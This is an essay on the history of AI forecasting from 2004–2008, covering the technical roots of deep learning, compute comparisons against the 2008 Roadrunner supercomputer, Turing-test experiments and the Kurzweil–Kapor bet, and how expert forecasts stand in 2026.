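The simplest way to apply the lesson of the 1950s is to multiply later forecasts by the error in an early one. Simon allowed ten years for a chess champion and it took forty, so his estimate was too short by a factor of four. Multiplying the 25 years that Kurzweil allowed at AI@50 by four gives 100 years, or 2106, which would put him among the voters who chose "more than 50 years". But the factor comes from a single forecast by two optimists. Applied to the median answer in Michie's poll, it gives 2172. Nothing that had happened by 2006 justified such a delay, because Michie's median date had not yet arrived.

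Robin Hanson looked at past progress instead of past forecasts. From about 2012 he informally asked some ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5 and 10 per cent. As AI Impacts notes, a field that covers 10 per cent of the distance every twenty years needs 200 years to cover all of it. An advantage of this method is that it asks experts about something they have seen. But the extrapolation assumes that progress continues at the same rate, and that experts can judge what fraction of the work is done without knowing what is missing. AI Impacts put similar questions to researchers in 2016 and, on a first look at the answers, did not find such long waits.

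If the field overcorrected, it probably did so more in what researchers were willing to discuss than in what they believed. In 2013, the most-cited AI authors gave Müller and Bostrom a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, which was 37 years away, whereas Michie's respondents had put it fifty years away. Recent rapid improvement in neural networks may have made the 2013 group more hopeful. However, few experts had publicly treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility since about 1973. Their silence left the subject to enthusiasts, whose predictions of its early arrival made it look even less respectable.

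Muehlhauser guessed that he might well have believed the founders after fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly in conversation with optimists such as Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thought, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He made this guess knowing how things turned out, but it suggests that the early failures are a better reason to examine each new argument than to discount every forecast by a fixed amount. People at the time could have found weaknesses in the founders' arguments, such as the leap from a few small programs to the whole range of human thought. They could also have found one in Kurzweil's 2006 argument, which did not show where the software would come from. This was a better reason to doubt his date than anything Simon had said in 1957.

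## Which ingredients of later AI existed by 2008

Researchers had already published a good part of what later worked by 2006, when Kurzweil could not say where the software for human-level AI would come from. By 2008 they had the standard method for training neural networks, a network with a lasting memory, a network that learned language by predicting the next word, and a way to train networks of many layers. Google had trained a program on more text than OpenAI later used for GPT-3, and Nvidia had started to sell graphics chips that programmers could use for general calculation. But nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind later language models, and the world's fastest computer would have needed more than 600 years to train GPT-4.

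### Backpropagation and networks with memory

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes an early example, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron. The machine, from the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed that limit, but a signal could then reach the output by many paths, and researchers had no accepted way to work out which weights had caused a mistake.

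In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented an answer in Nature, backpropagation. For each weight $w$, the program calculates how much the error $E$ would change if the weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program starts at the output and works backwards, reusing its results for each layer to calculate the layer before. One backward pass deals with every weight, at about twice the cost of running the network forwards. Because the method is so cheap, engineers can still use it on networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

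Bell Labs began to apply neural networks to handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 its technology went into commercial machines that read cheques. But neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. The standard AI textbook of 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covered them in one of its 27 chapters. Reading digits was useful, but there are only ten of them, and training took a great deal of data and computing.

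Sentences are harder than digits because they vary in length. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a summary forward. Backpropagation then has to trace an error back through every word, and the signal usually shrinks at each step. If 90 per cent of it survives each step, then after 100 words only

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

is left, and the network cannot learn that the hundredth word depends on the first. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution called long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM's memory cell carries its value forward by addition, so an error can travel back along it almost undiminished, and small parts called gates learn when to write to the cell and when to read from it. Schmidhuber worked in Lugano, Switzerland, one of several places outside the traditional centres of AI where people kept developing neural networks.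 LSTMs later became the usual networks for language, until the transformer replaced them.

### Predicting the next word

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. It thereby assigns a probability to any text:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

OpenAI later trained its GPT models on this same task. In 2003 most engineers used n-gram models, which count how often each short run of words occurs in a collection of text. Counting works badly for runs that are missing from the collection, and most are missing, because a language with 100,000 words has $10^{50}$ possible runs of ten.

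In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) replaced the table of counts with a neural network. They gave each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which the network learned while it learned to predict the next word. Words that people use in similar ways ended up with similar numbers. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom would therefore raise the probability the network gave to a sentence about a dog running in a room, even if that sentence wasn't in the training text. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had outlined the idea in a 2000 conference paper of the same title.

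The measure of success was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. On a collection of about a million words, the best n-gram model scored 312 and the network, averaged with a simple n-gram model, scored 252. On 14 million words of news, the scores were 117 and 109. Training the news network took about three weeks on 40 processors for only five passes through the text.

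An engineer who saw these results in 2003 could reasonably have kept using models based on counts of word sequences. Three weeks of computing had produced an improvement of about 8 per cent on the larger collection, less than the improvement on the smaller one. Bengio and colleagues noted that the news network showed no sign of overfitting (memorising its training text instead of learning general patterns), so longer training might have improved it further, but they could not easily find out by how much.

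Google was meanwhile counting word sequences, or n-grams, on a far larger scale. In a 2005 talk, Franz Och, the researcher behind its translator, showed that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the training text. His largest system used more than a trillion words and over a thousand processors. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes doctoral students in the audience who despaired of their unfinished dissertations. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reported a model trained on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), with up to 300 billion n-grams. If a five-word phrase is missing from the model's table, a method called Stupid Backoff drops the first word, looks up the remaining four and applies a fixed penalty.

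So Bengio had a network that could learn that cats resemble dogs, and Google had the text, but training the network on all that text would have taken too long. Bengio's cluster processed 70 million words in three weeks, counting repeats. At that speed, a single pass through Google's 2 trillion words would have taken about 1,600 years, or 66 years on a thousand processors.

### Deep belief networks

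A second obstacle was depth. Networks with many layers can build complicated patterns out of simple ones, but in the early 2000s researchers struggled to train them. Hinton (2005) noted that the human visual system has about $10^{13}$ connections. The first learning algorithm he described had difficulty with more than a few thousand. The latest could train a network with 1.7 million, which was still about six million times smaller than the visual system.

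Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained that network one layer at a time. The first layer learns to recognise regularities in the images, without anyone telling it which digit each image shows. The program then freezes the layer and uses its output as the data for the next. For the weight between an input unit $v_i$ and a unit $h_j$ in the layer above, the rule is

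$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

The first average is how often the two units are active together when the network is given real images, and the second is how often this happens when it generates its own. Learning stops when the two averages match for every pair. The second average takes a long time to calculate exactly, so Hinton and colleagues approximated it by stopping the image generation after a few steps. After training all the layers, they adjusted the whole network together.

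On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the network made 125 mistakes. Support vector machines, a rival method, made 140, and the best networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, without special adaptation to the task, made 150. The fifteen-digit margin over support vector machines could be partly luck, but the more important result was that a network with several hidden layers had learned well at all.

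Osindero spoke about this research at AI@50, and Legg's 2009 plan for AGI included deep belief networks. Both were right about the direction, but the method itself mostly fell out of use because engineers found that backpropagation could train deep networks directly once they had more data, faster chips and some better settings. Later systems depended much more on backpropagation, the 1986 algorithm, than on the 2006 method.

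### Graphics chips and ImageNet

The faster chips were graphics chips, whose ability to do many simple calculations at once impressed Legg in 2009. Engineers designed them to colour millions of pixels many times a second in video games. Before 2007, scientists who wanted to use them had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing a picture. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which lets people write fairly ordinary programs for its chips.

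Data came next, in 2009, when Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs that became the basis of an annual contest. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* recounts that it learned from 1.2 million photographs in five or six days on two graphics cards. It beat every other entry by a wide margin, including some that used specialised algorithms their designers had refined for years. AlexNet's designers suggested that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

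AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun had developed for reading digits. Its training method was also decades old. It had much more data and computing power than the digit readers of the 1990s, as well as several improvements to the network.

### The transformer and training at scale

Attention, the most important idea that did not exist in 2008, came from machine translation. A recurrent network has to compress all its input so far into a memory of fixed size. Translation researchers let such networks refer back to the original sentence and give more weight to the relevant words. In 2017 a group at Google dropped the recurrent part and built the transformer, a network made mainly of attention.

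For each word $i$, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well they match:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key. A language model restricts the sum to the current word and earlier ones, so that it cannot look at the answer. The hundredth word can therefore draw directly on the first. During training the network can also process all the words of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish each word before it starts the next. This suits graphics chips very well.

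OpenAI then trained larger and larger transformers to predict the next word. GPT-2, from 2019, could write fluent paragraphs that soon lost coherence. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers also found that these models' errors fall predictably as model size, data and computing power grow, much as Och's accuracy had risen with each doubling of text. This let a company estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it.

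### How far short the computers of 2008 fell

In June 2008 the fastest computer in the world was Roadrunner, which IBM had built for Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500 (2008), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, put it at 1.026 petaflop/s, or $1.026 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. A training run that needs $C$ FLOP would have taken it

$$T = \frac{C}{1.026 \times 10^{15}}$$

seconds, and a year has about $3.16 \times 10^7$ seconds.

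To estimate $C$ for a language model, multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens it reads and then by six. The six covers a multiplication and an addition for each weight on the forward pass, and twice as much on the backward pass. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and read 300 billion tokens (pieces of words, in its case), so

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}.$$

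OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts it between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*. A common estimate is $2 \times 10^{25}$. For GPT-2, the blogger dynomight compared four estimates and settled on $10^{21}$. The figure for AlexNet below is calculated as if both its graphics cards ran at full speed for six days, so it is an upper limit. The figure for Bengio's news model is calculated from the size of the network and the 70 million words it processed.

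| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Roadrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's news model (2003) | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | 5 seconds |
| AlexNet (2012) | at most $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ | under half an hour |
| GPT-2 (2019) | $10^{21}$ | 11 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | about 10 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | over 600 years |

Across Epoch AI's full range of estimates for GPT-4, training would have taken about 300 to 3,000 years on one Roadrunner. Finishing in three months would have taken about 2,500 Roadrunners.

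These times are rough. Roadrunner set its record on a benchmark, running at 74.5 per cent of its theoretical speed, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. A training run that sends data between thousands of processors for months might well reach a smaller share of it. But the record was for double-precision arithmetic, which is more exact than neural networks need, and less exact arithmetic is usually faster. Together, these corrections could easily change GPT-3's ten years to five or thirty, but neither is likely to matter much beside a gap of 600 years.

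### How better or worse algorithms change the gap

The table assumes the methods that each system's designers used. Older methods would have needed more computing for the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. By their estimate, it fell by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. Matching GPT-4 on Roadrunner with the methods of 2012 would therefore have taken about 14 million years, not 600.

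Better methods reduce the time Roadrunner would need. For GPT-4, that time would have to halve a little over nine times to fall from 600 years to one. If progress continued at the same rate, researchers would have methods that good about six years after GPT-4, with an uncertainty range of four to eleven years. GPT-3 needs only three or four halvings, so by this reckoning someone who took the methods of 2023 back to 2008 could have matched GPT-3 on Roadrunner in less than a year.

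That last calculation assumes that a better algorithm reduces the computing needed by the same factor on computers of any size, which seems to be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took small modern transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the network then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, those they tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10. Including others they found in the literature, the total factor for small models was still below 100, far less than 22,000.

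They found the missing savings by comparing networks of different sizes. At a fairly poor level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer. At a better level it needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of the leading models of 2017 about 77 times as much. By extending the curves to 2023, they could account for a total saving of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a correction in 2022 to how developers divided their computing between bigger networks and more text.

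The curves come from networks with fewer than 30 million weights, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM as the baseline, which did better than a two-layer one in their tests, but that may not hold for much larger networks. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than any particular number.

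Bengio's model of news text used less computing than the smallest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' curves. If somebody had invented the transformer in 2003 and tested it on a cluster like his, they would probably have measured and published a useful saving in computing, but had little reason to think it more important than the other savings being published.

### Whether the hardware of 2008 would have been enough

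McCarthy had long said that computers were fast enough and ideas were missing. The best modern case for a version of his view comes from dynomight, who asked why nobody built GPT-2 in 2005. Blue Gene/L, the fastest machine at the end of that year, could have trained it in about 41 days, or between 8 and 103 days using the lowest and highest of the four estimates of GPT-2's training compute. The laboratory that owned the machine was focused on nuclear weapons, and nobody knew about transformers or half a dozen other techniques. But dynomight thinks this only restates the question, since people could have looked for the techniques and paid for the machines if they had known what they would get.

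He answers that they didn't know how. When the US decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers understood the physics and could plan a route. In 2000, nobody knew how to improve language models much, what that would cost, or how good they might become. Progress therefore came in small steps. Cheaper computing allowed more experiments, some worked, and each success attracted people and money for the next.

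A reader objected that the text used to train GPT-2 might not have existed in 2005. OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text from more than eight million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had recommended them. Reddit opened only in 2005, so nobody could have filtered the web that way by then. But Google's 2 trillion tokens were perhaps two hundred times as much text, and a larger, messier collection would probably have been enough.

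Epoch AI calculated that sixteen million of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet, working together for three months, could have completed a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, enough to train GPT-4 even at the top of the range estimated for it. The cards alone would have cost about $5 billion. If GPT-4 needed only $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a fifth as many cards would have been enough, at about $1 billion, compared with roughly $400 million for the chips OpenAI used. But the cards date from 2012, and the calculation leaves out the cost of housing, powering and repairing millions of them.

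The opposing view is that scale was the missing ingredient. Ho and colleagues found that extra computing contributed more than better algorithms to the progress of language models from 2012 to 2023. Saphra and colleagues use the history of machine translation to argue that general methods with more data and computing beat methods that build in knowledge of the subject. For years after Och's talk, researchers tried to improve statistical translation with grammar and meaning. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, yet the final version of its statistical translator was an enormous table of phrases.

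The same history also shows the limits of scale. From 2007 Google had plenty of text and thousands of processors, but its n-gram models did not become anything like GPT-3. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by only the same amount, and a table of phrases cannot capture the resemblance between cats and dogs, however large it gets. In the 2010s, neural networks abruptly ended the growth of statistical translation.

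Both sides are partly right, because the transformer helps mainly at large scale, and scale helps mainly when the network can use it. Roadrunner could have completed a training run of $10^{19}$ FLOP in under three hours. Earlier researchers cited by Gundlach and colleagues estimated that a transformer is 20 to 50 times more efficient than an LSTM at that size. A laboratory without the transformer could therefore have made up for it by running an LSTM on the same machine for two to six days, but nothing could have made up for it at the size of GPT-4.

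The hardware of 2008 was enough for AlexNet and GPT-2, barely enough for GPT-3 with methods from fifteen years later, and far from enough for GPT-4. Even the smaller systems would have taken much more computing than the table shows, because designs rarely work the first time and each failed attempt takes days or weeks. A fluent text generator in 2008 would have changed the argument about how far away human-level AI was, even though it would not have been human-level AI itself.

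### Historians and participants

We now know which ingredients worked, but researchers at the time had to choose without that knowledge. Haigh describes an AI community that became more varied after the 1980s boom collapsed. Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Others bred programs by imitating evolution, and for a while many people treated artificial life as a close relative of AI. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent knowledge as probabilities that a person can inspect. In 2011 Pearl became the first AI researcher for many years to win the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio did not receive it until the 2018 award. A careful reader of the literature in 2006 would have considered neural networks promising, but not the most promising idea in the field.

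Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science (2006) and Nils Nilsson's history of AI (2010) both appeared before AlexNet, so neither could be built around deep learning. That makes them useful for recovering what seemed important at the time. Haigh writes with knowledge of the outcome, but he disagrees with the usual story in several places. In his other columns for Communications of the ACM, he argues that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened and that the real one was a two-decade slump after the 1980s boom. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. On this account, all the forecasts of 2004–2008 were made during an AI winter.

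Haigh also points out that people who worked on neural networks usually called their subject machine learning, because the name "AI" had a bad reputation and researchers in logic dominated the main AI societies. In 2011 the chair of the leading European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested. This affects how to read the period's surveys on how far away general intelligence was, because they were done at AI conferences while much of the research that would matter was being presented at other meetings.

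He is sceptical of the marketing of AI. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* summarises his view that calling language models "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect abilities that the models lack. This gives him some reason to stress that statistical prediction and AI have separate origins, but the evidence that they do is good. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM gave up encoding the rules of language and instead trained a speech recogniser on text, including 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. IBM did not call this AI. By 1984 the system could recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

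Participants' stories need more care. Haigh repeats one from the journalist Cade Metz, in which Hinton and two graduate students went to Microsoft in 2009 and within months matched a speech recogniser that the company had worked on for over a decade. The story flatters Hinton and leaves out the decades of neural network research he brought with him. Saphra and colleagues base their account of Och's talk on the memory of one author who attended it about eighteen years earlier. They wrote to reassure language researchers that large companies would not make them irrelevant, and a story about an earlier, exaggerated panic suits that purpose. Both stories may be true, but they could have been embellished over the years.

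Records written before the outcome was known are more reliable than later accounts. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2003 that training large networks took a lot of computation but was feasible. Hinton wrote in 2005 that the algorithms of the day would struggle with networks the size of the visual system. Legg's plan of 2009 is better evidence of foresight than anything he or his colleagues have said since DeepMind succeeded. None of these documents contains a prediction that training a network to predict the next word would produce a machine that could write essays and computer programs.

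### Whether deep learning was a sudden breakthrough

Deep learning was discovered gradually. Its training algorithm dates from 1986, LSTMs from 1997, Bengio's language model from 2000, Hinton's deep networks from 2006 and the transformer from 2017. None of these alone would have brought human-level AI much closer. In the years between them, researchers made many small improvements and the price of computing kept falling.

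The change felt sudden to people in the affected fields. Speech researchers lost a decade's lead in months, and vision researchers lost theirs in a single contest. Steady progress can easily feel sudden because few people pay attention to a method while it is still losing. Suppose an established method gains one point a year on some test, and a new one starts 40 points behind but gains five a year. The new method takes ten years to catch up. Two years later it is eight points ahead, and people look for the cause in those two years.

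Progress also came in jumps. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes account for most of the gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023, so progress was less smooth than an average halving time suggests. McCarthy would have recognised the transformer as one of the ideas he thought were missing. But he expected such ideas to make up for a lack of computing, and the transformer needed an enormous amount of computing before anyone could see how good it was.

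## How the forecasts stand against AI in 2026

By October 2026, the dates given in some of the 2004–2008 forecasts had passed. Forecasts of human-level AI before 2020 were wrong. Forecasts of 2029 or later are still open, as are forecasts that it will never arrive. This record favours the pessimists, because forecasts with early dates are tested first. A forecast of 2085 can fail before then only if human-level AI arrives early, so nearly all the forecasts that have failed so far were made by optimists.

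Narrower forecasts tell us more, because people have missed those in both directions.

### Failed, borne out and open

The fairest test of a dated forecast is whether a machine that fits the forecaster's own description existed by that date.

| Forecast | Test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voss (2006): AGI in less than ten years | A system that learns and reasons across many kinds of task by early 2016 | Failed |
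| Six AI@50 voters (2006): within 10 years | A machine that simulates every aspect of human intelligence by July 2016 | Failed |
| Hsu (2007): champion-level Go within ten years, by brute force | Victory over the best players by October 2017 | Right date, wrong method |
| Bainbridge's experts (2005): an AI adviser that understands its user's emotions by 2025 | A product that people use this way by 2025 | Borne out, on a generous reading |
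| Kurzweil (2002): a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | The rules of his bet with Kapor | Open |
| Legg (2009): 90 per cent sure of AGI between 2018 and 2036 | Roughly human-level AGI within that range | Open |
| Aaronson (2008): probably centuries or millennia | Fails if human-level AI arrives this century | Open, though he has withdrawn it |
| Fifty AI@50 voters (2006): never | Fails if such a machine ever arrives | Impossible to confirm |

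Forecasts of human-level AI before 2020 were wrong under any plausible definition of the term. GPT-2, the best-known language model of 2019, produced text that became incoherent within a few paragraphs. Goertzel's ten-year plan doesn't belong in the table because it depended on funding that never came.

Legg's forecast is harder to judge. He later thought that 2025, the single year he had considered most likely, was too early. But his 2009 probability curve reached 50% only at about 2027, so missing the most likely year counts little against the forecast as a whole. At the end of 2011 he made a prediction that is easier to check, that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. I'd call this prediction a near miss, because separate networks had learned each of these skills by the end of 2019, and DeepMind's Gato,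 a single network that handled several of them, followed in 2022.

### Hsu's forecast for Go

In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, wrote that he believed engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force search that had beaten Kasparov at chess. The best Go programs at the time could not beat good human players, and Hsu wrote that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force.

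He had worked out how it might be done. A Go player chooses among about 200 moves at each turn, nearly ten times as many as a chess player. Alpha–beta search cuts the number of positions from $b^d$ to about $b^{d/2}$. Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning, in which the program asks how a position would look if the player skipped a turn, and drops the line if the position is still good. If the program does this repeatedly within its search, the number falls to about $b^{d/4}$. For a search twelve moves deep, that is a reduction from

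$$200^{12} \approx 4 \times 10^{27} \quad \text{to} \quad 200^{3} = 8 \times 10^{6}.$$

The program also has to score the positions it reaches, which means working out which stones the opponent can capture. Hsu thought scoring each one might require examining between a thousand and a million further positions. At a million, the total is $8 \times 10^{12}$ positions, which would take eight seconds at a trillion positions a second, the speed Hsu guessed would be required. He expected the chips of 2017 to allow a hundred times that speed.

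His forecast came true more than a year before the date he gave. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported that DeepMind's program of that name had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A University of Alberta timeline lists its later victories, 4–1 over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and 3–0 over Ke Jie in 2017.

But AlphaGo did not work the way Hsu expected. It used Monte Carlo tree search, like MoGo, and guided the search with two neural networks. One suggested promising moves. It learned from 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict an expert's next move 57 per cent of the time, and then improved by playing against itself. This network could beat strong Go programs without any search. The other network estimated who would win from a given position. Deep Blue had searched thousands of times as many positions in its chess games as AlphaGo did in its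 Go games.

AlphaGo does not show that Hsu was wrong to claim brute force could succeed at Go, since nobody built his full machine. But he expected success by 2017 because of faster chips and better pruning, and what was missing turned out to be learning. A blogger who answered him in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* was closer on the method, calling Monte Carlo search obviously the most promising direction.

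Other experts missed the date by much more. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a former Scottish chess champion who had spent most of his life on game-playing programs recalled telling anyone who would listen that champion-level Go would take until about 2035. He had an impressive record, having correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994 and, in 1968, bet McCarthy and Michie £500 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years. But both predictions were that something would not happen soon, and a person can get that right without knowing how or when it will happen. After AlphaGo's first victory, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many had expected to wait at least another ten years.

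### The Turing test in short conversations

No program came near to passing for a person in 2006, but by 2026 several had done so in a properly controlled experiment. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then say which was the person. The 126 students and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen as the person half the time.

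The researchers told some of the language models to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They later repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and a newer model, GPT-5.

| Machine | Chosen as the person, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
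| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. This could happen because they compared both parties with their own idea of a person, and GPT-4.5 matched that idea better. They mostly made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Ignorance was one of the best clues that someone was human. Some of the researchers at AGI-09 had expected this kind of result.

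The results also settle Turing's forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27 per cent of the time, so the forecast came true about 25 years late. The threshold was never very demanding. ELIZA, which has no understanding of anything, fooled people in 23 per cent of games, and 30 per cent would have been enough to meet it.

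### The terms of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

None of this wins Kurzweil his bet, because *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets much stricter terms. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. At the message rate of Jones and Bergen's longer games, two hours would allow about 176 messages per conversation instead of 22. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, sit on the committee that appoints the judges and choose its third member, so Kapor's side can press for judges who know how to question a machine.

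The computer has to pass in two ways. At least two of the three judges must call it human. They also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the people. If each judge independently has a chance $p$ of calling the computer human, the chance that at least two do so is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If the computer is a perfect imitation and each judge guesses which of the four is the machine, then $p$ is three quarters, and the computer passes this part 84 per cent of the time. The ranking is harder, because a perfect imitation is only as likely as anyone else to finish in the top two, which gives it slightly better than even odds of passing when ties are included. A machine that nobody can tell from a person could therefore easily fail a trial by bad luck.

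The chance to repeat the test favours Kurzweil, who can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't make clear how many the computer must pass, and an argument about that seems quite likely.

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor asked for a machine that communicates by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil has not tried to win on easier terms. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman got publicity for supposedly passing the Turing test, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that Kurzweil found it lacking and published a transcript to show why. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

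The experiment closest in length to the bet's test comes from Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. It passed, with 17 of 36 judges identifying the person correctly, 16 mistaking the machine for the person and three undecided. Many judges went wrong because they took colloquial language as a sign of a person, and the model imitated it well.

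The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but everyone played judge and respondent at once, and judges asked only five questions on average. The sample is also too small to rule out that judges can spot the machine nearly two times in three. Nor do the games show how a machine would do in a two-hour interview with a practised judge. The 2026 experiments give some idea of what such a judge might do. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

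Forecasters disagree about whether Kurzweil will win his bet. In September 2025, the 524 people who had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave him an 85 per cent chance. Two months later, his chance was 52 per cent in a play-money market listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Even the lower figure is a marked change from AI@50, where many participants rejected his claim that a machine would pass within 25 years.

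### Hanson's survey and the 200-year extrapolation

Hanson's informal survey is a useful record of how slow progress looked from inside the field in the 2000s. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that work on probability, the area he knew best, had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He then put the same questions to a few others who had been in the field for twenty years, and most put their own subfield's progress at less than 10 per cent.

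At a constant speed, a field that covers a tenth of the distance in twenty years needs 200 years for the whole distance, and one that covers a twentieth needs 400. These figures depend heavily on the speed staying constant. If a field has covered 10 per cent in twenty years and its speed doubles every twenty years, it covers 20 per cent in the next twenty years and 40 per cent in the twenty after that. It then covers the last 30 per cent at a speed of 80 per cent per twenty years, so it arrives in less than 50 years from now instead of 180.

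*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, calculates a wait of 372 years for human-level AI from Hanson's responses, but only 36 years from a larger survey that asked the same question a few years later, in 2016. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was accelerating. The answers of those who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield imply a wait of 142 years. They had seen more of the slow decades, so they were better placed to describe past progress, but not necessarily to predict what came next.

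It is unclear how many of Hanson's own respondents saw acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) says only one did, but a later AI Impacts calculation gives 44 per cent of those who answered. Hanson kept adding people until 2017, which may explain the difference.

Hanson's method also assumes that each subfield progresses separately, at its own pace. In the following decade, one method, training large networks on data, advanced translation, speech, vision and question-answering together. A researcher who said "5 per cent" in 2012 may have described the previous twenty years accurately and still had no way to foresee this. The extrapolation was a reasonable warning against enthusiasts but a poor estimate of the date.

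### What experts have forecast since 2009

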